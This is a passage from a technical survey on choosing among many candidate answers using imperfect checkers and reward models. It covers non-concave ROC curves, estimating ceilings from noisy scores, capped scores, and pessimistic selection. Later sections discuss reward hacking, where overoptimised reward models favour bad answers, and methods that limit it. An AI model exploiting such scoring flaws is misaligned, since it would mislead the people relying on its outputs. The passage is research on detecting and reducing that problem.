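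The decline implies, by a theorem of Dorner and colleagues, that the ROC curve was not concave for at least some of the problems. On those problems, the highest scores were worse evidence of a right answer than somewhat lower ones. The decline doesn't show whether the cause was independent heavy-tailed error or wrong solutions with unusually large errors. The training may have contributed, since training on 100 solutions to each problem gives a checker few examples of mistakes that occur once in a thousand solutions.

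In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied checkers that accept or reject programs. Language models wrote the programs for two sets of coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run the program on particular inputs. They used these tests as the checker and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether a program was actually correct. One wrong program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

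The study drew at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, several weaker models were less accurate than GPT-4o was with a single program per task.

Iyengar, using HumanEval data that Stroebl and colleagues had released, reports an apparently opposite trend. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that pass rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because Iyengar measures how often a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues measure how often a passing program is wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose that every right program passes, that a strong model is right 90% of the time, and that a weak one is right 10% of the time. If their wrong programs pass at the two rates above,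 97% of the strong model's passing programs are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program that passes does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the models they plotted, even if computing was free. At that ratio, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the programs that pass on that attempt are right. Easy tasks produce a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where passing programs are more often wrong. Their curves decline because of the assumed harm; if a wrong program were no worse than no program, further attempts couldn't reduce the score with an accept-or-reject checker.

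### Newer experiments

Dorner and colleagues tested their formula on individual GSM8K questions. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from Qwen3 or Llama models and asked other models from those families to reason about each answer and mark it from 0 to 10. They usually averaged five marks per answer to get a finer scale. They estimated each checker's ROC curve from the scored answers and used it to predict how accurate selection would be.

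The predictions were very close to the simulated accuracies, but this mostly confirms the algebra, because Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to simulate the selection. Their comparison of different checkers is more informative. On one question, several checkers gave almost identical accuracy for pools of up to three answers and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, checkers based on Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B also performed equally well with few samples, and a clear gap appeared only with more samples.

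A simpler experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied the checker and kept the answers fixed. A small language model gave 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions, and 20.9% of the answers were right. A perfect checker picked a right answer whenever a question had one, and the other checkers were worse versions of it.

| Method of choosing among 32 answers | Accuracy |
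|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

A checker that was right 70% of the time did much worse than choosing the most common answer. With 10% of verdicts flipped, r is 9. If 20.9% of the answers to every question were right, the limiting formula would give an accuracy of 70%, well above the measured 53%. But the formula applies to each question separately, and the share of right answers varies between questions. About 23% of questions had no right answer in the pool, and many others probably had very few. When r is above 1, this variation always makes the average accuracy lower than the formula gives for the average p.

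In Iyengar's experiments, having several imperfect checkers vote improved accuracy on one benchmark and barely changed it on another. Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, which makes r about 1.84. A majority of nine such verdicts accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, which lowers r to about 1.79. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. Voting changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, voting made the judges accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones, and it raised accuracy by 4.8 points in pools of 64.

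Taking the highest score can be better or worse than voting. Iyengar also tried a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score was right 86–93% of the time in pools of 4 to 64 answers, while selecting by judges' verdicts was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge's verdict.

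Forecasts for top-score selection were also very sensitive to the tails of the score distribution. Iyengar predicted the accuracy of selection from pools of up to 16 software patches scored by a language model. One version of the forecast was 5 points too high, and replacing the observed tails with normal ones made it 7 points too low. A 12-point change in pools this small suggests that assuming normal errors is risky even when selection is light.

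### What a flat accuracy curve can mean

If accuracy stops rising at 60% as the pool grows, the checker may have reached its limit, new draws may only be repeating earlier answers, or the remaining 40% of questions may have no right answer in their pools. These causes need different remedies, but the accuracy curve looks the same in each case.

The most useful extra measurement is *coverage*, the share of questions with at least one right answer in the pool, which is also the accuracy a perfect checker would achieve. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near 43% accuracy while coverage reached 98%, so almost all of its errors came from choosing a wrong answer when a right one was available. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition tasks, wrong programs seldom passed the available tests, but the models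 never solved most of the tasks, so a better checker would add little.

High coverage can be misleading too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets an average MATH problem right 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage in ten tries if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar measured only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Thousands of draws produce right answers to most of these, but those answers are hard to select. If one answer in 1,000 is right, a checker with r = 9 raises the accuracy to only 0.9%, and reaching 50% takes an r of about 1,000. Some of the rare right answers may also come from wrong arguments that happen to end in the right number.

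Researchers can also choose questions that rule out one cause of failure, the lack of a right answer to select. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests selection only on questions with at least one right and one wrong answer among 32, so every failure is a failure of selection. On 3,483 such questions from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the paper's new checker did so 3.1% of the time. These rates don't apply to all questions, because the test leaves out those where the model's 32 answers were all right or all wrong.

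*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) instead varies the checker's strength. It compares code checkers built to reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs with one that accepts everything and one that uses all the available tests. If accuracy levels off at a higher value with each stronger checker, selection is the obstacle. If it levels off at the same value, the obstacle is generation. Even a checker that accepts every right program and rejects 75% of the wrong ones has r = 4, which limits accuracy to 63% when p = 0.3.

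Repetition is harder to recognise because it can occur at any level of accuracy. Suppose the model gives only five distinct answers to a question and the checker always gives the same answer the same score. Once all five have appeared, the highest-scoring answer never changes, so accuracy on that question ends at 0 or 1. The average over many such questions can settle anywhere between. Counting the distinct answers as the pool grows would reveal the repetition. Iyengar assumes independent draws in his formula and warns that duplicates may bias its predictions in large pools.

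If the candidate pool is the problem, drawing from a second model may help less than expected. Mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH gained 1.6 points, rather than the 5 expected if their failures were unrelated, because the two models tended to fail on the same problems. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that giving the model tools to zoom in and retrieve more frames while it generated candidates left coverage unchanged. Where a majority vote already did as well as the pool allowed, adding a checker didn't help and sometimes made the results significantly worse.

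Average accuracy can also stay flat while accuracy on individual questions changes. The limit depends on each question's p and r, so stronger selection may improve the answers to some questions and worsen the answers to others. Plotting easy and hard questions separately would show this, and a developer could then use large pools only for the questions that benefit.

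## Estimating the ceiling from noisy scores

The ceiling of a pass-or-fail goal is known in advance, because no answer can be better than correct. For most goals, nobody knows the ceiling beforehand, such as how good a model's best possible essay would be or how far a human could jump. If only scores are visible and their error is unbounded, the highest score so far is a poor estimate of the ceiling, because it eventually passes the ceiling and keeps rising as more scores are added. In the running example with normal errors, the typical top score in a pool of 100 is already 0.25 above the ceiling.

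### Endpoints without error

When observations contain no error, statisticians estimate the endpoint from the k highest of them, where k is a small share of the total. For most familiar distributions, the amounts by which these observations exceed a high threshold roughly follow a single formula. The share of excesses larger than y is

(1 + γy/a)^(−1/γ),

where a is a scale and γ is the *extreme-value index*. If γ is negative, the share reaches zero at y = −a/γ, so the estimated ceiling is the threshold minus a/γ. If the goal's density near the ceiling behaves like D^(α−1), where D is the shortfall, γ is −1/α. For a uniform goal it is −1.

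The method of probability-weighted moments needs only two averages to estimate γ and a. I₁ is the average excess. I₂ is the same average with weights that run from nearly 0 for the largest excess to 1 for the smallest. Then

γ = (I₁ − 4I₂)/(I₁ − 2I₂) and a = 2I₁I₂/(I₁ − 2I₂).

Suppose we can observe the uniform goal directly and we take the top 200 of 5,000 values. The threshold is about 0.96 and the excesses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04, so I₁ is 0.02 and I₂ is 0.0067. This gives γ = −1, a = 0.04 and the correct ceiling of 1.

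An index of zero doesn't settle whether a distribution has an endpoint. The normal and Negative Fréchet distributions both have γ = 0, but only the second has an endpoint. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário, 2014) gives an estimator that works for bounded distributions whether γ is negative or zero, without estimating γ. The estimate is the highest observation plus a weighted average of gaps further down the ranking. The paper also gives a test of whether γ is zero. A clearly negative γ is evidence of an endpoint, but a result consistent with zero doesn't rule one out.

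Normal error makes the scores' index γ zero whatever the goal's distribution, because the scores no longer have an endpoint. In a finite pool, however, the estimate of γ can still be negative. For the top 200 of 5,000 scores in the running example, the same two averages give an estimate of about −0.18 and a ceiling of about 1.8. The standard error of the γ estimate is about 0.09, so in roughly half of such pools an analyst would wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that the scores have a ceiling. In larger pools, the estimate of γ moves towards zero and the estimated ceiling rises.

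### Assuming the shape of the goal's distribution

The ceiling is much easier to estimate if the analyst knows the shape of the goal's whole distribution. *Estimating the endpoint of a uniform distribution under normal measurement errors* (Schneeweiss, 2003) assumes that the goal is uniform between 0 and an unknown ceiling, and the error is independent and normal with a known standard deviation σ. Twice the average score is then a reasonable estimate of the ceiling. Maximum likelihood, which picks the ceiling that makes the observed scores most probable, does better. In simulations with a ceiling of 1, a σ of 0.2 and 100 scores, its estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with a theoretical 0.07 for twice the average. Both figures are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scores, so four times as many scores would halve them.

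This accuracy depends on the goal being uniformly distributed, because most of the information comes from ordinary scores. If the goal's density instead fell to zero in a straight line, the average goal would be 1/3, and doubling it would put the ceiling at 0.67 instead of 1. More scores would reduce the spread of the estimate but not correct this error.

### Assuming only the shape near the ceiling

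Goldenshluger and Tsybakov (2004), in *Estimating the endpoint of a distribution*, take a less demanding approach. For normal error with known σ, they subtract the typical size of the largest error from the top score:

estimated ceiling = top score − σ√(2 ln n).

The goal's density only has to behave like a power of the shortfall near the ceiling. Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018), in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*, extend the result and show how slowly the estimate improves. Its error shrinks like (ln ln n)/√(ln n), or like 1/√(ln n) if α is known and the analyst multiplies the subtracted amount by

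1 − (α + 1)(ln ln n)/(4 ln n).

At the faster rate, halving the error still requires raising n to the fourth power. In the running example, the uncorrected estimate averages about 0.75 with 5,000 scores and 0.79 with a million. The correction raises these to about 0.86 and 0.89.

Goldenshluger and Tsybakov describe their estimators as minimax optimal, meaning that no other method has a worst-case error of a smaller order of magnitude. Brunel and colleagues point out that the supporting proof covers only a modified version of the problem. They prove a weaker limit for the related task of finding the outline of a convex region from noisy points, where no method can converge faster than 1/(ln n)². A faster method may therefore exist, but it would probably still converge slowly.

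In practice σ is usually unknown too. *Endpoint estimation for observations with normal measurement errors* (Leng, Peng and colleagues, 2018) estimates it from the spacing of the top scores. Co-author Wang's 2018 dissertation, *Statistical Inference for the Haezendonck-Goovaerts Risk Measure*, describes the method in full. Far enough into the upper tail, the i-th highest of n scores is approximately b + σ√(2 ln(n/i)). Subtracting one top score from another removes the ceiling b and leaves a multiple of σ. The method averages such differences over the k highest scores, with more weight on the highest, and uses the resulting estimate of σ in the formula above.

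The method works for any positive α, provided the goal's distribution follows a power law closely enough near the ceiling. The error in the estimated ceiling is of order σ√((ln n)/k). A larger k would reduce this error, but the approximation fails further down the ranking, so k can grow no faster than roughly (ln n)². The error therefore shrinks only logarithmically in n, as it does when σ is known.

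Wang reports simulations with 5,000 scores per sample, including one of the running example shifted down by 1. Ordinary endpoint estimators missed the ceiling, mostly by overestimating it, while the new estimator came close with k = 10. But this success depends on two errors that partly cancel. With k = 10 in the running example, the method estimates σ at about 0.12 instead of 0.2, and the ceiling at about 1.08. With k = 50, it estimates σ almost exactly but puts the ceiling at about 0.76.

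The method replaces an integral with a sum of k terms. For k = 10 the sum is only about half as large as the integral, so the method underestimates σ. This offsets the formula's tendency to put the ceiling too low. Wang chose k = 10 by comparing estimates with the true ceiling in trials where it was known, which can't be done with real data.

### The limit of the long jump

Leng and colleagues applied their method to long jumpers' personal bests, in metres, treating wind as the error. Outdoors, the extreme-value index was indistinguishable from zero (−0.05 for men and −0.09 for women), as expected if the error is normal. Indoors, where there is no wind, it was clearly negative (−0.29 and −0.34), so they estimated the indoor limits by probability-weighted moments. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The standard deviation of the error is inferred from the gap between the longest jump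 and the estimated limit.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes, outdoors | 776 | 1,176 |
| Longest outdoor jump | 8.95 | 7.52 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Human limit, from outdoor data | 8.31 (7.81–8.81) | 7.20 (6.92–7.49) |
| Longest indoor jump | 8.79 | 7.37 |
| Human limit, from indoor data | 8.79 (8.23–9.35) | 7.39 (6.85–7.94) |

In a bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, Gruisen (2017) repeated the analysis with slightly different data and found outdoor limits of 8.39 and 7.27. Nine outdoor results exceeded the thesis's indoor limits, and eight of them had a tailwind. This fits the wind explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if tailwinds were less common among ordinary results.

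The outdoor estimates seem too low to be human limits. A man has jumped 8.79 m indoors, without any wind, which is almost half a metre beyond the men's estimate of 8.31 m. Carl Lewis jumped 8.87 m outdoors into a slight headwind. The intervals include the best indoor jumps, but the men's interval doesn't include Lewis's outdoor jump.

The small values of k, 8 for men and 6 for women, are also a problem because they make the sum fall even further short of the integral. Correcting for this would raise the men's σ to about 0.4 and lower the estimated limit to about 7.5, below every personal best in the data.

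Wind also doesn't fit the assumed error well. A personal best is the longest of many jumps, so it is more likely to come from a day with a helpful wind, and its error probably doesn't average zero. Athletics rules disallow records set with a tailwind above 2 metres per second, which limits how much wind can add.

### The limit of the 100 metres

Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, estimate a limit without an error term. They collected 25,244 times from 5,618 men and 11,654 times from 2,528 women between 1991 and 2023, using up to five annual bests per athlete. After converting times to speeds, they found extreme-value indices of about −0.20 for men and −0.17 for women. The estimated ultimate records are 9.56 seconds for men, against a world record of 9.58, and 10.34 for women, against 10.49. With 95% confidence, the limits are no lower than 9.49 seconds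 for men and 10.20 for women.

They give each athlete a separate distribution of speeds with its own endpoint, and define the ultimate record as the best of these endpoints. The differences between athletes are large. When one of a man's times is among the fastest 1,000, on average 63% of his other times are too. If all the men had the same distribution, the figure would be about 4%.

Allowing for these differences reduces the variance of the estimate by about 35%. The same fast athletes repeatedly set the top times, so the number of very fast times varies less than it would if every time came from one common distribution.

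The ultimate record in this study is the endpoint of the scores. It includes any help from the wind, because a legal wind-assisted time still counts as a record. Leng and colleagues wanted to find the endpoint of the goal, which is harder because they first had to separate ability from wind.

### If the error isn't normal

The method of Leng and colleagues fails badly if the errors are Laplace. The spacing between top scores then stays the same as the pool grows, instead of narrowing, so the method's estimate of σ keeps rising and it subtracts too much. In the running example with Laplace error, a million scores and k = 200, it estimates the ceiling at slightly below 0, the value of the worst candidates. Larger pools lower the estimate further.

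An analyst who knows that the errors are Laplace can do much better. If s is their scale and f_U is the density of the scores, the density of the goal is exactly

f_V(u) = f_U(u) − s² × (second derivative of f_U at u).

The ceiling is the point above which the right-hand side stays at zero. Estimating a second derivative takes a lot of data, but far less than the normal case requires. Goldenshluger, Tsybakov and Zeevi describe a result by Neumann for locating a jump in an otherwise smooth density. For Laplace error, it gives a best possible rate of n^(−2/7), so halving the estimation error takes about 11 times as many scores.

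Laplace error is therefore worse than normal error for finding a nearly perfect candidate, but better for estimating the ceiling, because normal error blurs sharp edges much more. According to *Average derivative estimation under measurement error*, this difference between smoother and rougher errors affects many other estimation problems.

An analyst can also estimate the ceiling when the error is heavy-tailed, if the shape of the goal's distribution is known. In *The width of a uniform distribution*, Benšić, Sabo and Hamedović consider a uniform quantity measured with Student's t error of unknown scale, as when estimating the size of an object in a noisy medical image. As in Schneeweiss's model, ordinary observations carry information about the edge, so the analyst doesn't have to rely on the most extreme ones.

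### Can scores show that a ceiling exists?

If σ is unknown, scores alone can't show whether the goal has a ceiling, however many there are. Normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same distribution as the sum of two independent normal parts with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.16. If the smaller part is a real difference in quality and only the larger part is the judge's error, the goal is uniform plus a normal part, which has no upper limit. The distribution of scores is still exactly the same as for the uniform goal with an error of 0.2.

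At a score of 2, the expected goal is 0.96 if the goal has a ceiling and 1.34 if it doesn't. Each further point of score adds almost nothing to the expected goal if there is a ceiling, and at least 0.36 if there isn't. Leng and colleagues can estimate σ only because they assume a ceiling exists.

Scoring the same candidates several times would let us estimate σ if the judge made a fresh error each time. This wouldn't work for a reward model that always gives an answer the same score, because its error on that answer never changes.

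An analyst can't prove from a finite sample that a ceiling exists, even if they know σ or can see the goal without error. Suppose one candidate in a billion has a goal of 5 and all the others are below 1. A sample of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such a candidate, so no test could reliably tell this population from one with a ceiling of 1. A sample can put a lower limit on the ceiling, but an upper limit requires an assumption about candidates too rare to appear. For the sprint records, Einmahl and He assume that the pattern among the fastest few per cent of times continues beyond the fastest time yet run.

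## Choosing well when the ceiling is known

Sometimes the ceiling is known without having to be estimated. If quality is the share of a customer's requirements that a program meets, it can't exceed 100%, and someone choosing between programs can use that limit.

The chooser can still take the top score. Another option is to *cap* the scores by treating all those at or above the ceiling as equal and picking one of those candidates at random. If no candidate reaches the ceiling, the chooser takes the top score. The chooser can also limit selection, either by taking the top score from a smaller pool or by picking at random among the candidates above some threshold. The most demanding option is to calculate the expected value of the goal at every score, E[V | U = u], and take the candidate whose score has the highest expected value.

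The table applies these rules to 10,000 candidates from the running example, in which the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Rule | What the chooser must know | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | Only the scores | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Capped scores | The ceiling, on the judge's scale | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Best pool size up to 10,000 | How good the winners of different-sized pools really are | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
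| Highest expected goal | The distributions of the goal and the error | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Capped scores give practically the same result in every pool of more than about a hundred, whereas the top-score rule approaches the limits of 1, 0.86 and 0.5 found earlier as the pool grows.

### What a cap costs and what it saves

A candidate with shortfall D reaches the ceiling if its error is at least D. Among the tied candidates, the density of D is therefore proportional to

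f_V(b − D) × P(X ≥ D).

For the uniform goal and normal error, the average shortfall is σ√(2π)/4, or about 0.63σ. With σ = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.125, so the expected goal is just under 0.875. The same calculation gives an expected goal of 0.86 for Laplace error and 0.87 for Student's t.

With capping, an error of 1 raises even a worthless candidate's score to the ceiling, and an error of 200 has the same effect. The three results are so close because the shape of the error's tail beyond 1 makes no difference. Capping is also the same as threshold selection with the threshold at the ceiling, so with independent error it can't do worse than a random draw.

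With normal error, the capped rule does about as well as taking the top score from thirty candidates, however much larger the pool is. In a pool of 10,000, the cap makes the result 0.07 worse if the error is normal and 0.26 better if it is Student's t. A chooser who is sure the error is one of these two should therefore cap the scores if the chance of Student's t is more than about one in five.

The cap also helps if poor candidates are harder to judge. In the earlier two-group example, with a pool of a few hundred thousand, capping the scores at 1 raises the winner's expected goal value from about 0.32 to 0.80, although about 12% of the candidates tied at the cap are still poor.

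### If the cap is in the wrong place

A cap set too low discards real differences between candidates. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) compared a cap on a reward model's scores with smoother ways of bounding them. The cap reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores for answers that aren't good, but it also gave excellent answers the same score as acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with no bound.

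The next table shows how much the cap's position matters in the running example when the pool is large enough to contain candidates above the cap.

| Cap | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 1 (the ceiling) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| None, in the limit | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

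A cap that is 0.2 too low causes a loss of between 0.03 and 0.05, and a very low cap causes a large loss whatever the error's tail. The effect of a cap that is too high depends on the tail. It produces a gain with normal error, no change with Laplace error and a loss with Student's t, though even a cap at twice the ceiling is better than none in a very large pool. A chooser who knows the ceiling only roughly can therefore still benefit from a cap.

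The cap has to be on the judge's scale, because the judge's average error changes the effect of a cap even though it doesn't change a ranking. If a judge scores everyone 0.3 too high, a cap at 1 has the same effect as a cap at 0.7 with an unbiased judge.

### Ranking by expected goal

A chooser who knows the error's distribution doesn't need to cap the scores, because ranking candidates by expected goal is at least as good as any other rule that uses only the scores. If the error is log-concave, as normal error is, this chooser can take the top score. With Laplace error, all candidates who score above the ceiling have the same expected goal, so capping the scores at the ceiling gives the same ranking as a chooser who believed the error was Laplace would use.

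With Student's t error, a higher score no longer always means a higher rank. The expected goal peaks at a score of about 1.06, so a candidate that scores 3 ranks level with one that scores about 0.64. In a large pool, the top-ranked candidate is the one with the score closest to 1.06.

A chooser could get nearly the same result more crudely by discarding every score above 1.1 and taking the highest of the rest. In a large pool, this gives an expected goal of about 0.88 with Student's t error, 0.86 with Laplace and 0.87 with normal. The cutoff acts like a *rejection point* in robust statistics, which is the size beyond which an outlier has no influence on an estimate. Stead and colleagues explain that this has the same effect as removing the outlier from the sample.

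Ranking by expected goal requires knowing the tail of the error distribution, and few choosers do. A chooser who assumes normal error takes the top score, but if the error is really Student's t, the top scorer in a pool of 10,000 has an expected goal of 0.61. A chooser who makes the opposite mistake loses less, picking a candidate with a score near 1.06, whose expected goal under normal error is 0.86 instead of the 0.94 available. Correctly assuming Student's t would gain only about 0.016 over the cap. Knowing the tail helps more when the error is normal, because the chooser can then safely use the whole pool.

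### Errors that stay below the cap

Capping does not help with errors that leave a score at or below the ceiling. Suppose a tenth of the candidates are worthless but written in a style that always earns a score of exactly 1, and the rest follow the running example with normal error. A chooser who caps the scores picks a worthless candidate 58% of the time, and the expected goal value of the pick is 0.37, compared with 0.45 for a random draw. Taking the top uncapped score from a few thousand candidates would avoid the problem, because some of the other candidates score above 1.

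Rare errors of this kind can ruin the top-score rule as well. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied goals and scores that both lie between 0 and the same maximum, so no score can exceed the ceiling and a cap there would change nothing. They describe the reward model only by ε², its mean squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, best-of-n falls short of a good reference model by at most

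C/n + √(n × ε²),

where the goal's maximum is 1 and C measures how rarely the language model produces the kind of answers that the reference model gives. The first term shrinks as good answers become more likely to appear in the pool. The second grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also prove that losses of about the size of the second term really occur for some reward models.

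Suppose the judge scores every answer exactly right, except that one answer in 10,000 is worthless and scores 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. But a pool of 100,000 answers almost certainly contains at least one of these worthless answers, and choosing the highest score selects one.

A bound based on ε² must hold for the worst judge with that average error, so it can be far too pessimistic for a particular judge. In the running example, ε² is 0.04 for all three kinds of error. The second term reaches 1, the whole range of the goal, at 25 candidates, but with normal error the winner keeps improving well beyond that number.

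Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It chooses a cut-off λ and gives each answer a weight of

(score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ.

β is the strength of the caution, and the rule sets λ so that the average weight is 1. The chooser then accepts answers with probability proportional to their weights. Unlike best-of-n, this method limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many candidates there are.

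In the example with the rare worthless answers, suppose the goal is uniform and β is 0.005. Then λ is 0.9 and the largest weight is 20, so the chooser picks a worthless answer about 0.2% of the time, whatever the pool size. The expected goal is about 0.965, while under the top-score rule it tends to 0 as the pool grows. A smaller β would put more weight on high scores, but also on the worthless answers. The best β depends on ε² and on how common good answers are, and the chooser may not know either.

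Huang and colleagues tested the cautious rule on three sets of questions: GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The language model Phi-3-Mini wrote the answers, and four reward models scored them. On GSM8K, picking the answer that the weakest reward model scored highest out of 8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, best-of-n did slightly better than the cautious rule. The cautious rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β but didn't look for the best n.

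*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) develops a related idea of pessimism for best-of-n. It derives its guarantees for a normally distributed goal, where the best candidate in the pool improves without limit as the pool grows, so they don't carry over directly to a goal with a ceiling.

### Asking a second judge

A second score with independent error helps with all three kinds of tail. The chooser can send the candidates that score at or above the ceiling to another judge, whose errors have the same distribution, and keep those that do so again.

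| | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the ceiling once | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Reached it with both judges | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Candidates per survivor | 43 | 57 | 63 |

The improvement is largest for Student's t. A worthless candidate has a 1 in 620 chance of reaching the ceiling with one judge, but only about a 1 in 380,000 chance with both. The second judge also adds fairly little work, because it only has to score the 6–8% of candidates that passed the first.

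Averaging the two scores and taking the highest average would be a mistake in a very large pool with Student's t error. One huge error can produce a huge average, so the expected goal still returns to 0.5.

A second judge can also help a chooser find the best pool size. Selection inflates the winner's original score but not a fresh one, so if the second judge's errors average zero, the average fresh score of many winners estimates their average goal value. With about a thousand winners for each pool size, the estimate would usually be within 0.02 of the true average. That is enough to detect the decline from 0.86 to 0.82 when the pool grows from 25 to 100 with Student's t error.

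All of this depends on the judges making different mistakes, and the language models Iyengar used as judges often made the same ones. A style that both judges overrate would get through both rounds.

### Bounded rewards in training

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's scores can bound the scores too. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. The method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of a new answer to the same question, then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which lies between 0 and 1, to the difference. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference.

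The sigmoid keeps scores in the same order, so it would make no difference to best-of-n. In training, it acts in theory as a soft cap on the score. The best penalised model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), and Fu and colleagues set the penalty strength β to 0.005. Without the sigmoid, each extra point of score would multiply an answer's probability by e²⁰⁰. With it, an answer that beats the reference by 5 points already has a reward of 0.993, and any higher-scoring answer gets at most 3.8 times as much weight.

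They first trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a set of human-style requests with rated answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the trained model's answers beat its answers from before this training. The table shows these win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the difference from reference answers | 70.8% |
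| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Limited to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |

The method in the last row may have failed because its limits moved. As training raised the average score, the upper limit rose too, so it never really acted as a ceiling. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the limits in the second row also moved and that method did well. In a separate test, a fixed cap of 5 on the score reduced reward hacking.

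Fu and colleagues also found that the reward model's implied preference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 and then became unreliable. If a judge's scores stop being informative below the ceiling, the best cap is probably the score at which that happens, even if some better answers score higher.

Bounding the reward with a sigmoid mainly prevented collapse and did little to improve the best model reached during training. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with a different algorithm, GRPO, nothing collapsed, and the original scores gave a slightly higher final win rate than the sigmoid, 84% compared with 81%. With Llama3.1-8B and GRPO, the sigmoid slowed the decline in win rate but didn't stop it. The win rate ended near 62%, compared with 52% for the original scores and 74% for a method that trains directly on people's preferences without a reward model.

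### Choosing how hard to select

A developer who expects the true goal to peak and then decline as selection gets stronger can also look for the best strength of selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) does this for best-of-n and two variants. *Soft best-of-n* picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives the top-scoring candidate. *Best-of-Poisson* uses a pool of random size, and one number controls the average size.

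Their tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers whose scores and true quality are both known. It replaces each score with its percentile, so that one very large score can't dominate, and looks for the selection strength at which expected true quality stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is where true quality and percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers. Raising λ moves probability towards higher-scoring answers, which helps only as long as those answers tend to be better.

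Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded goal, the expected goal under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The earlier example of a judge who misreads one candidate in a hundred is a counterexample, because the winner's expected goal rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem holds for best-of-n if a candidate's expected goal rises with its score up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise, a method that looks for a flat point could settle at the bottom of a dip, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

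One experiment used 60,000 answers from Pythia-1.4B to a single request, with a score designed to equal true quality except among the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With pools of about 50 or more answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic test used small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. Where the true score rose and then fell, tuning λ reached the peak. Where the small reward model was always misleading, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores it.

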